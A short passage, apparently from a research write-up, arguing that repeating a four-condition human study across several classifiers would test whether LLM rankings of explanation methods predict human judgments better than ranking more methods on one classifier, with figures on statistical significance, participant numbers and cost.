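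A single study of this kind can show whether the favourite method helps people with one classifier, but not whether LLM rankings predict human ones in general. Repeating the four-condition study on different classifiers would be more informative than ranking more methods on the same one, because with six methods, Spearman's ρ has to reach 0.89 to be statistically significant. If the LLMs did no better than chance at predicting which of the two methods helps people more, they would be right on all five of the classifiers in five such studies only about 3% of the time. Those five studies would need 1,400 people and cost about $8,400.
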